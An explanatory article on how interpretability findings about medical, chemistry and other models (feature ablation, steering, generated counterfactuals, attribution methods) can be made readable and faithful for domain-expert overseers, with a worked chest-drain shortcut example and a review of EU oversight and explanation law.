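# Explaining changes made inside AI models in the terms of clinicians, chemists and lawyers

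## What is translated, and what an overseer needs from it

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the millions or billions of internal numbers it sets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

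Researchers have worked for decades to narrow that gap. Early studies of image models found that the first layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019, a series of papers catalogued the grammatical information that can be read from a language model's internals. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied their tools to models with billions of parameters.

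A finding of this kind is usually a list of numbers and a measured change in the model's output, and most of the people best placed to judge it cannot read it in that form. A radiologist can tell whether a model that interprets chest X-rays bases its output on medically sound grounds. A chemist can do the same for a model that predicts toxicity, and a lawyer for one that sorts contracts. The overseer is the person responsible for judging whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, and here that person is an expert in the domain but not in machine learning. A translation is any version of the internal finding that the overseer can read.

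### Activations, directions and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers (for an X-ray, the brightness of each pixel), computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple rule such as "replace negative results with zero", and passes the results on. The last layer produces the output, for instance a probability of disease. The list of numbers at one layer while the network processes one input is the activation, written h. If the list has 1,000 entries, h is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the latent space of that layer. (Real image models hold one such list for each patch of the picture. A single list is enough to follow the argument.)

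One entry of h seldom means anything on its own, since the same entry may be high for ribs, for wires and for the letter in the corner of the film. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are lines through latent space along which some property of the input or output appears to vary. A direction d is a list as long as h, usually scaled to length 1 (a unit vector). Multiplying h and d entry by entry and adding up the products gives h·d, which measures how far h lies along d. The linear representation hypothesis is that properties correspond to directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network fits in more properties than h has entries by letting their directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues class both as hypotheses, and much of what follows depends on them.

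Someone who already knows what to look for can find a direction using labelled examples. They can average the activations for X-rays with a drain and subtract the average for X-rays without one, or they can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the activation as its input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. First it computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

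fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Then it adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, giving a reconstruction ĥ of the activation:

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In the basic version, training lowers the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between h and ĥ. The second is a penalty that grows with the strengths and pushes most of them to exactly zero. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, the dictionary might have 16,000 entries, of which perhaps 50 are active on any one image. Each entry is a feature, which has a direction and, on each input, a strength.

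Features in the dictionary have only numbers, such as 4,117, until a person or another model labels them with short descriptions in ordinary words. The dictionary is also only one possible inventory of what the network represents. Barez and colleagues list its known faults: some features never switch on, some are duplicates, some properties are split over several features, and some features come out differently when the same training starts from a different random seed. A translation of a feature carries over these faults and leaves out whatever part of h the dictionary failed to rebuild.

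### Changing the activation

A feature that switches on whenever a drain is in the picture shows a correlation. To learn whether the output depends on the feature, a researcher has to change the activation and let the remaining layers run on the changed version, h′. The word for this is intervention, and most interventions take one of these forms:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + c·d. The number c sets how far to push, and a negative c pushes the other way.
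- Ablation removes the direction: h′ = h − (h·d)d, for a unit vector d.
- Patching brings in the activation h_B that the model produced on another input: h′ = h_B. The researcher can also patch along a single direction and leave the rest alone: h′ = h + ((h_B − h)·d)d.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h·d = 2.6. Steering with c = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6). Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with d is zero, as it should be. Patching along d from a second input with h_B = (1, 2) gives (2.76, 0.68).

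When the direction comes from an SAE, researchers often set the feature's strength f to zero instead, giving h′ = h − f·d. If the SAE assigned the feature a strength of 2, this removes only 2 of the 2.6 units along d. The other 0.6 came from elsewhere in the activation and remains. "Ablating the feature" may therefore refer to slightly different operations in different papers.

The effect of an intervention is the output afterwards minus the output before, y(h′) − y(h). It applies to one input, one layer and one size of change. It is not a share of the total, because later layers combine their inputs non-linearly. Several ablations can each cause a large drop, and those drops need not sum to the total.

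### The chest drain

The following case and its numbers are invented, but the case is based on a well-documented one. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a flexible tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. A model estimates from an X-ray that the probability of pneumothorax is 0.82. A researcher finds a feature that is active on images with a drain and sets it to zero. The estimate falls to 0.35, so the model was using the treatment as part of its evidence for the disease. The effect is −0.47, or a fall in the odds from about 4.6 to 1 to about 0.5 to 1.

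*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing model for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that cases without a drain were strikingly common among the pneumothoraces it had missed. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The model's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model performed worst on the patients who most needed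 it.

*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites an earlier system that lost 13.2% of its sensitivity on images without chest tubes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in newly trained classifiers, which scored 0.85 on images with tubes and 0.77 on images without them.

These gaps could arise without the models relying on the drain, since doctors may put drains into patients with larger collapses, which may be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides evidence against this explanation. Models gave higher probabilities to images with a drain even when the patient had no pneumothorax on record. However, a patient with a drain and a normal lung may have had a collapsed lung recently, and traces could remain. An intervention therefore adds to a comparison of patient groups, because it changes the feature while keeping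 the patient the same.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes along the image half of MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from X-rays and written reports together. AUC was slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). The probes' confidence began to differ between the groups late in the network, from the thirteenth block on, where earlier experiments with artificial marks had led the researchers to expect a local object to show up. But when they checked five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained a drain, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is real. Drains remain a standard test case for this kind of fault. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, uses training sets in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases have a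 drain.

Back to the invented case. The radiologist could receive the result in any of these forms:

| Form | What the radiologist gets |
|---|---|
| Altered image (a counterfactual) | The same X-ray with the drain gone, next to the new estimate of 0.35 |
| Marked region (an attribution, a score for each part of the input) | The original X-ray with colour along the course of the tube |
| Label | "Tube entering through the chest wall" |
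| Free text (from an activation reader, which turns one activation into text) | "A chest tube is in place on the right side, which suggests pneumothorax" |
| Standard radiology term | "Chest tube" |

Most of these leave out how much the estimate depends on the tube, which is where the fault lies. The radiologist learns from the label and the standard term only that the model registered a tube, as any decent model would. Unless the translation includes the −0.47, a radiologist could read "chest tube", see one in the image, and be reassured.

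### Readable, plausible, faithful, checkable

A translation is readable if the overseer can understand it without knowing machine learning. It is plausible if an expert finds it reasonable, faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and checkable if some further observation could show it to be wrong. People tend to run these together, and they come apart easily:

| Statement about the X-ray model | Readable | Plausible | Faithful | Checkable |
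|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The estimate rests on the visible edge of the collapsed lung, and the drain plays no part" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "The estimate depends heavily on the drain" | yes | not as medicine | yes | yes |
| The 1,000 numbers of d, with the effect of −0.47 | no | no way to tell | yes | by an engineer |
| "The model takes the overall appearance of the chest into account" | yes | yes | too vague to say | no |

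The second row is the main concern. The statement is medically backwards, because a drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, but it is a believable account of what a badly trained network might do to anyone who has heard that networks learn shortcuts. A radiologist asked to rate explanations for "reasonableness" could therefore rate it either way. If the rating is about medicine, the false first row would score higher than the true second one, and choosing translations by how sensible they sound would filter out the ones that expose a fault.

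In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a simpler model used to explain another model is either unfaithful to it or not known to be faithful. If the simpler model matched the original completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need it. They would rather have domain experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

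That argument is strong against any explanation of the whole model. It is weaker against a claim like "setting this feature to zero lowers the estimate by 0.47 on this image", which can be exactly true while leaving almost everything out. Afroogh and colleagues themselves distinguish completeness from faithfulness. The difficulty returns when someone replaces "this feature" with "the drain", because the ablation did not test whether that word fits the feature. Their preference for checking outputs also has historical support, since a radiologist found the drain problem by going through a pile of errors, without access to activations.

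### What clinicians ask for

The nearest evidence on what overseers want comes from interviews about clinical decision support, software that gives a doctor a risk estimate or a recommendation. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviews came from an earlier study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which defined AI experts as people with hands-on experience of building or introducing models in health care. The interviewer asked clinicians what information they would ideally like, and AI experts what clinicians ought to receive. Both groups also looked at three existing formats for documenting a model.

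AI experts put technical characteristics and performance figures first. Clinicians cared less about technical transparency and more about how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines. Their needs varied with their role and clinical setting. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support when a system is uncertain or wrong.

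These preferences come from sixteen people in one country, which is thin evidence, and they do not show what would help clinicians catch a model's errors (trials with clinicians provide some evidence on that). They do fit a wider pattern, however. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative studies, found that clinicians often struggled to apply these systems to their tasks. They also doubted the assessments for individual patients because the software lacked context that they had. They valued insight they could not easily get elsewhere, such as a way to explore what a possible treatment would do.

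For the X-ray model, a clinician needs more than "chest tube" or "−0.47". A usable explanation would be closer to "If the patient has no drain, a low estimate is weak evidence against a collapsed lung, so examine the film yourself." The ablation shows one effect on one image, which is not enough to justify a rule about patients without drains. That would take a comparison like the one by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, across many patients and on the hospital's own data. Once the rule is known, an overseer also needs somewhere to send the finding, and this is where the Dutch clinicians felt unsupported.

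### What European law requires

Two EU laws are relevant here, and they protect different readers. The AI Act deals with the overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what can help with interpretation, but it does not require anyone to examine the model's internals. All of these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

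The word "correctly" matters because a readable, plausible translation that misdescribes the model would lead a radiologist to misinterpret the output, and it is hard to see how that could help a provider comply. The duty about automation bias is less strict. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions how anyone could enforce a requirement of awareness, and argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance.

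None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Those products include medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*, Section A, point 11). The Commission had proposed moving medical devices to a section where most of the Act would not apply, but Parliament and Council decided against it in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's page *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. So an X-ray model that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device has until August 2028, and a model already on sale by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly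 afterwards. A separate revision of the medical device rules is still under negotiation. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, covers the person affected by a decision. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. According to the judgment, reproduced by the legal database BAILII, when she asked how the rating was reached, she received a statement that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts. The translation she received was readable but, in that court's view, unfaithful,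 and she had no means of checking it. A court-appointed expert thought she would need the formula, her own values for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula does not meet that standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

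In the vocabulary above, the Court requires an explanation that is both readable and faithful, and it accepts a counterfactual as one possible way to provide it. But the Court's counterfactual changes an input, such as an address or age, rather than an activation. That may be enough for a credit score with a handful of named factors. An X-ray has no separate field for a drain, so somebody first has to produce a convincing image of the same chest without one.

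The judgment helps the person herself least with checking the explanation. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

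## Decoding a changed internal state into an image, molecule or text

To see the same chest without its drain, the radiologist needs a network that can draw X-rays. An encoder E turns the X-ray x into a list of numbers, z = E(x). An engineer adds a multiple of a direction d, as in steering, and a generator G turns the changed list back into an image:

x′ = G(z + c·d)

The radiologist sees x and x′ side by side, usually with the classifier's estimate for each. By raising c in small steps, the engineer can also make a series of images and play them as a short film. The recipe carries over to molecules, where G writes out a chemical structure as text. (A language model needs no separate generator, because its own later layers write the text, though a large c can garble it.)

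### What ties the picture to the classifier

In much of the medical work, z belongs to an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, and is not an activation of the classifier. In the invented case, zeroing a feature inside the classifier lowered its output to 0.35. An autoencoder's picture of the chest without a drain does not show that intervention, because the picture is a new input. The classifier might give it 0.35, 0.6 or the original 0.82, and the only way to find out is to run the classifier on it.

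If f is the classifier, the comparison is about f only when:

- f(x′) really differs from f(x), and in the direction the explanation claims;
- decoding alone changes little, so that f(G(z)) is close to f(x);
- G can draw whatever f responds to, including thin lines and faint textures;
- x′ and G(z) differ only in the property that the explanation names.

A shifted image should be compared with G(z), the image decoded without a shift, rather than with the original, because decoding alone can change a classifier's estimate. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) passed X-rays through their autoencoder without any shift. The classifiers' estimates fell by an average of 0.12 for images with the disease in question and 0.04 for images without it, so the rebuilt images had lost something the classifiers used. If the invented chest X-ray followed the average for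 images with disease, decoding alone would lower its estimate from 0.82 to 0.70. If the shifted image then scored 0.35, the shift would account for only 0.35 of the total fall of 0.47. Cohen and colleagues' difference maps do use G(z) as the baseline.

### The early X-ray work

Latent shift, the method in that paper, uses the classifier to choose the direction d. For each entry of z, the engineer computes how much the classifier's estimate would rise if that entry rose slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which serves as d. Applying the same rule directly to the pixels would give an adversarial example, an image with scattered changes that are too faint to see but still alter the output. Changing z and decoding it with the generator pushes the changes towards features an X-ray could contain.

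When z was a long list of numbers, the changes were spotty and did not clearly vary the disease. With a shorter list, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but if the list was too short, small structures such as the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues settled on 4,608 numbers.

Two radiologists then looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, once with conventional heat maps and once with the latent-shift films. On a five-point scale, the films raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15. Their confidence in the false alarms rose by 0.04, which is compatible with no change, though a fall would have been better. One radiologist became sure that the model sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube. The same radiologist thought the model's trouble with pneumothorax showed in both formats, so this insight may not have come from the films.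 The researchers suspected the image size was the cause, because the fine edge of a collapsed lung is hard to see at 224 by 224 pixels.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to convert whole X-rays from pneumonia to healthy lungs and the reverse, instead of using a latent direction. In a GAN, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An ordinary GAN changed the classifier's prediction on only 37.75% of test images, so a generator can learn to translate between sick and healthy lungs and still reveal little about a particular classifier. When the researchers also penalised the generator for each image that failed to change the prediction, the figure rose to 94.68%.

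### The comparison with heat maps

Mertes and colleagues then compared their pictures with two kinds of heat map. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the patches that matter most. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the output back through the layers to the pixels. The analysis covered 118 people from an online work platform. Each person saw one of the three formats and predicted how the classifier had labelled 12 X-rays, half of which it had got wrong.

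The counterfactual group did much better at this than the LRP group (by 1.47 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 1.55). Its members also described the classifier's reasoning more accurately, for instance by mentioning cloudiness in the lungs, and were more satisfied with the explanations. They trusted the system more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group, which understood the classifier less well.

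Only eight of the 118 participants reported any experience in health care. The prediction task also suits counterfactuals, because the generated image nearly always gets the opposite verdict. Anyone who sees cloudy lungs turn clear can infer that the classifier had labelled the original as pneumonia, which they can't infer in this way from a heat map of important regions. The edits were deliberately strong, because the training pushed the classifier's output towards complete certainty in the other class. Mertes and colleagues warn that experts might find such changes exaggerated. They suggest aiming just past the decision boundary, but had not tested this thoroughly.

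There is little other evidence to compare with it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, five of which used counterfactuals. They call the 118-participant study the most rigorous of these and note that its participants were not experts, but their total of 861 clinicians appears to include all 118.

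### Newer generators, and doing without one

The successors differ mainly in how closely they tie the image to a classifier. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) trained a linear probe in an autoencoder's latent space on labelled X-rays, 250 with a finding and 250 without it, and moved along the resulting direction. The procedure doesn't use a diagnostic model, so the image shows how the autoencoder represents a finding such as an enlarged heart. It is evidence about a diagnostic model only if someone runs that model on it.

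The results were uneven even as drawings. The researchers measured how much the changed area overlapped with boxes marking the finding (shared area divided by combined area, so 1 is perfect). Their best direction scored 0.36 for an enlarged heart, against 0.29 for latent shift. It scored 0.04 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, against 0.10 for latent shift, and close to zero for small nodules. Small findings often produced no meaningful change in the image.

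MoPaDi, a system for microscope slides of tumours, ties the image much more closely to the classifier. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that takes as input the same 512 numbers, z, that the generator uses to make the image. The direction in which z is changed comes from the classifier's weights or its gradient. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by z. It also receives the original slide converted to noise, which helps it keep details unrelated to the edit.

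One of Žigutytė and colleagues' classifiers predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic marker in bowel cancer. They separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in its predictions. This check is useful because a classifier that relied on staining would be responding to how the laboratory prepared the slide. The method works only for classifiers built on MoPaDi's own encoder, so a hospital using another model would have to establish the link between model and image again.

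*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole approach because it explains one black box with another. The paper tests the GANterfactual method and MoPaDi on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. On the brain scans, by two pixel-based measures, every GAN edit differed more from its original than 99% of pairs of different images in the dataset differ from each other. The GAN outputs also closely resembled one another, as if the network had learned a single way to change the classification. Some of MoPaDi's diffusion outputs showed a completely different sample.

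Their alternative does not use a generator. It starts from an image classified as healthy, finds the most similar image classified as diseased, and identifies the pixels in the diseased image that are sufficient for that classification. It then shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy image towards those values until the classifier labels the image diseased. This worked 85% of the time on the brain scans, with a tight limit on how much the image could change, and 67% of the time on the skin lesions, with a looser limit.

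This method does nothing to keep the result medically sensible, and Kelly and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to be for an audit. If a grey smudge changes the classifier's output from "no tumour" to "tumour", the overseer has learned something true about the classifier. That seems right, but the smudge may also be an input no scanner would ever produce. Latent shift used a generator to avoid this problem. A radiologist would learn that the classifier is fragile, but perhaps not much about how it behaves on real patients. Whether clinicians find such images useful is still untested.

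### Molecules

Some chemistry models contain their own decoder, so the concern about using a second network doesn't apply. SMI-TED, an IBM model, takes a molecule as text, compresses it to 768 numbers and can reconstruct the text from them. The text is a SMILES string, in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches and matching digits show where a ring closes. Ethanol is CCO, acetone is CC(=O)C and benzene is c1ccccc1.

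Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on these lists for 5 million molecules. Its dictionary has 6,144 features, of which 80 are active on any one molecule. They set a feature to zero, rebuilt the list and let SMI-TED decode it. In one example, zeroing feature 758 replaced a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) with a five-carbon pentyl chain and kept the core of the molecule. SMI-TED also replaced an amine with a methyl group, and a fluoride with a methyl, a hydroxyl or another halogen.

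A chemist can read all of this at a glance, and would probably object to the pentyl chain. Replacing a polar group with a nonpolar chain removes the carbonyl but also changes the molecule's size and solubility, so any difference in behaviour between the two molecules cannot be attributed to the missing carbonyl alone.

The systematic test covered 2,501 features on 10,000 drug-like molecules, with up to 100 molecules per feature. Ablation produced new, valid molecules for 749 of the features, or 30%. The paper plots rates for each feature but gives no overall share of valid results. Features that produced more invalid strings also changed their molecules less consistently. A valid string follows the rules of grammar and bonding, but the molecule it describes may be unstable or impossible to make.

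When the researchers changed single entries of the 768 instead, they never got a different valid molecule. This suggests that changing features works better than changing raw entries. The two tests weren't quite equivalent, though, since they set the entries to their average and the features to zero.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic recalculated three numerical descriptors of molecular properties after ablation. The descriptors reflect carbons with a triple bond, the surface area of atoms in a certain band of refractivity, and three-membered rings. They treat the results as showing a causal link between feature and descriptor. But they used three molecules per descriptor, chosen because the feature was strongest there, so the results demonstrate the effect without measuring how often it occurs. They did not test whether ablation makes a molecule less toxic, which they leave to future work.

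SMILES notation is another possible source of error because it can represent the same molecule in different ways, such as CCO and OCC. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied MolFormer, an encoder-only chemistry model, in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* They found that rewriting a molecule as another valid SMILES string changed the model's internal state more than corrupting the string did, largely because many early features track position in the text. If SMI-TED behaves similarly, which neither study tested, a large change in its latent space could correspond to little or no chemical change.

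### Faces, tissue slides and satellite images

Counterfactuals can also help identify what an unlabelled feature represents. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) steered the internal state of vision models up and down along a feature and decoded both versions into images. They gave the pairs to a language model that accepts images and asked it to name the difference. They scored each label by having a model use it to predict which new images activated the feature. The table gives the average F1 score, a percentage that balances false alarms against misses, with chance at about 50.

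| Images shown for contrast | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images without the feature | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals did slightly better on faces, but on tissue and satellite images they did worse than showing no contrasting images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept. Glasses and hats are local and additive, so a generator can remove them without changing the face. "Open water" may fill the picture, and it is unclear what the same scene would be without it.

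The explanation is plausible, and it would group a chest drain with glasses rather than with open water, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The gain on faces was 1.3 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. When Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, wrote them, counterfactuals did worse than random images on faces too (64.7 against 66.9). The tissue slides also had a different generator, and its quality may partly explain the result there.

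### What an expert can notice by eye

The generator G has to invent typical detail for whatever z leaves out, and experts are poor at spotting the result. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists did no better than chance at telling generated images from real ones at 128 by 128 pixels. They reached 71% accuracy on chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, where artefacts were visible. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, fifteen specialists averaged 61% accuracy on knee X-rays.

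In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds often received middling ratings for realism. The researchers chose not to compare the classifier's predictions on matched pairs of images, so the ratings measure only plausibility.

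Those experts judged images one at a time. A missing rib is much easier to see with the original alongside, but the radiologist still can't tell whether the shift or the decoding removed it. To find out, they also need the unshifted reconstruction G(z), shown as a third picture with its own estimate.

Properties that change together are harder to deal with. Most of the pneumothorax cases that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a drain, so a direction computed from such labels will mix the drain with the collapsed lung. A radiologist may well notice that both have disappeared from the image, though they could miss a slight change in brightness or staining. They can't tell by looking which change lowered the classifier's estimate. To find out, the engineer has to remove the drain alone, then the signs of collapse alone, and run the classifier each time.

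Another problem is that the vector z + c·d may lie where no real input would fall. If c is large enough, the image visibly distorts, which is one reason Cohen and colleagues limited their shifts by how far the prediction moved. But a good generator can hide the problem by drawing an ordinary-looking chest from a vector that no real chest would give. For molecules, software automatically rejects invalid strings, but a valid string can still come from an unrealistic vector. For images, an engineer can encode x′ again and check whether the result lands near z + c·d. If it doesn't, the picture does not show the state the engineer set out to decode.

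## Marking the parts of the input that drive a feature

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Unlike a generated counterfactual, it doesn't change the input. In an X-ray, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. In a molecule, each atom gets a score, and in a clinical note, each word does.

"Contributed" is vague, though. Any such score compares the output with what it would have been under different conditions, and attribution methods differ mainly in which conditions they use for the comparison.

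### Integrated gradients

The simplest score for a pixel is its slope, which is its entry in the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this score can miss an input that matters, using a model with a single input, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on it.

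Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline r, an input that stands for "nothing there" (for images, usually a black one). It moves in a straight line from r to x, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with r = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole rise. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and the engineer can easily check whether that was enough by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(r).

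The choice of baseline can affect which parts of the image are highlighted. If r is black, every black pixel scores zero, even if the model relies on it, because xᵢ − rᵢ is zero. Air is dark on an X-ray, so the air beside a collapsed lung would score close to zero, and most of the colour could land on brighter things nearby, such as ribs and tubes.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores clustered on lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, so the network apparently relied on the lesions' boundaries. They also scored atoms in networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one of these networks, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours, which makes little chemical sense. This led them to find a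 flaw in the network, which was not fully combining its information about atoms with that about pairs of atoms.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the input. Let v(S) be the output when the model sees only the parts in the set S. With n parts, part i scores

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

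where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only does some averaging. Reveal the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and φᵢ is the average amount by which the output rises when part i appears.

The invented X-ray can be divided into the drain, the edge of the collapsed lung, and the letter in the corner of the film. With all three covered, the estimate is 0.10. With one part visible, it is 0.61 for the drain, 0.31 for the lung edge, and still 0.10 for the letter. With two visible, it is 0.80 for the drain and lung edge, 0.65 for the drain and letter, and 0.35 for the lung edge and letter. With all three visible, it is the original 0.82.

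| Order of appearance | Drain adds | Lung edge adds | Letter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, edge, letter | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Drain, letter, edge | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Edge, drain, letter | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Edge, letter, drain | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Letter, drain, edge | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Letter, edge, drain | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

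The averages add up to 0.72, the difference between 0.82 and 0.10. The drain's 0.50 averages over partly covered films, whereas covering the drain on the radiologist's complete film has an effect of 0.47. Both numbers are correct. In this example, zeroing the drain feature also has an effect of 0.47, but in a real model covering the drain and zeroing its feature could have different effects.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered all methods that give each part one score and add the scores up. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

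- the scores, added to the starting value, equal the output;
- a missing part scores zero;
- if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

They named their version SHAP.

Shapley values and integrated gradients each have a uniqueness theorem, but the two methods can score the same inputs differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the score equally, because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorems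 single out integrated gradients only after someone has chosen the class of methods and the path.

Computing v(S) also requires choosing what to put in place of the hidden parts, because an image model cannot run on a film with missing regions. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that match the visible parts, but common ways of computing it treat the parts as independent, even though drains and collapsed lungs are strongly related. The number of sets also doubles with each added part. Three parts take 8 runs of the model and thirty take about a billion, so in practice software uses a sample of the sets.

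### From the output to an internal feature

An engineer can set F or v to the strength of feature 4,117 instead of the model's final output. The scores then show which pixels switch that feature on. The radiologist also needs to know whether the feature affects the estimate, because a feature can be strongly active and make no difference to it.

Concept relevance propagation shows which parts of an input drive a prediction through a particular concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. The engineer picks a layer, sets to zero every share that doesn't run through the chosen concept, and continues down to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) splits a prediction of "dog" into separate maps for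 fur, snout and eye. The engineer can also add up the relevance that passes through a concept to measure how much it contributed, and can do the same for a region of the image.

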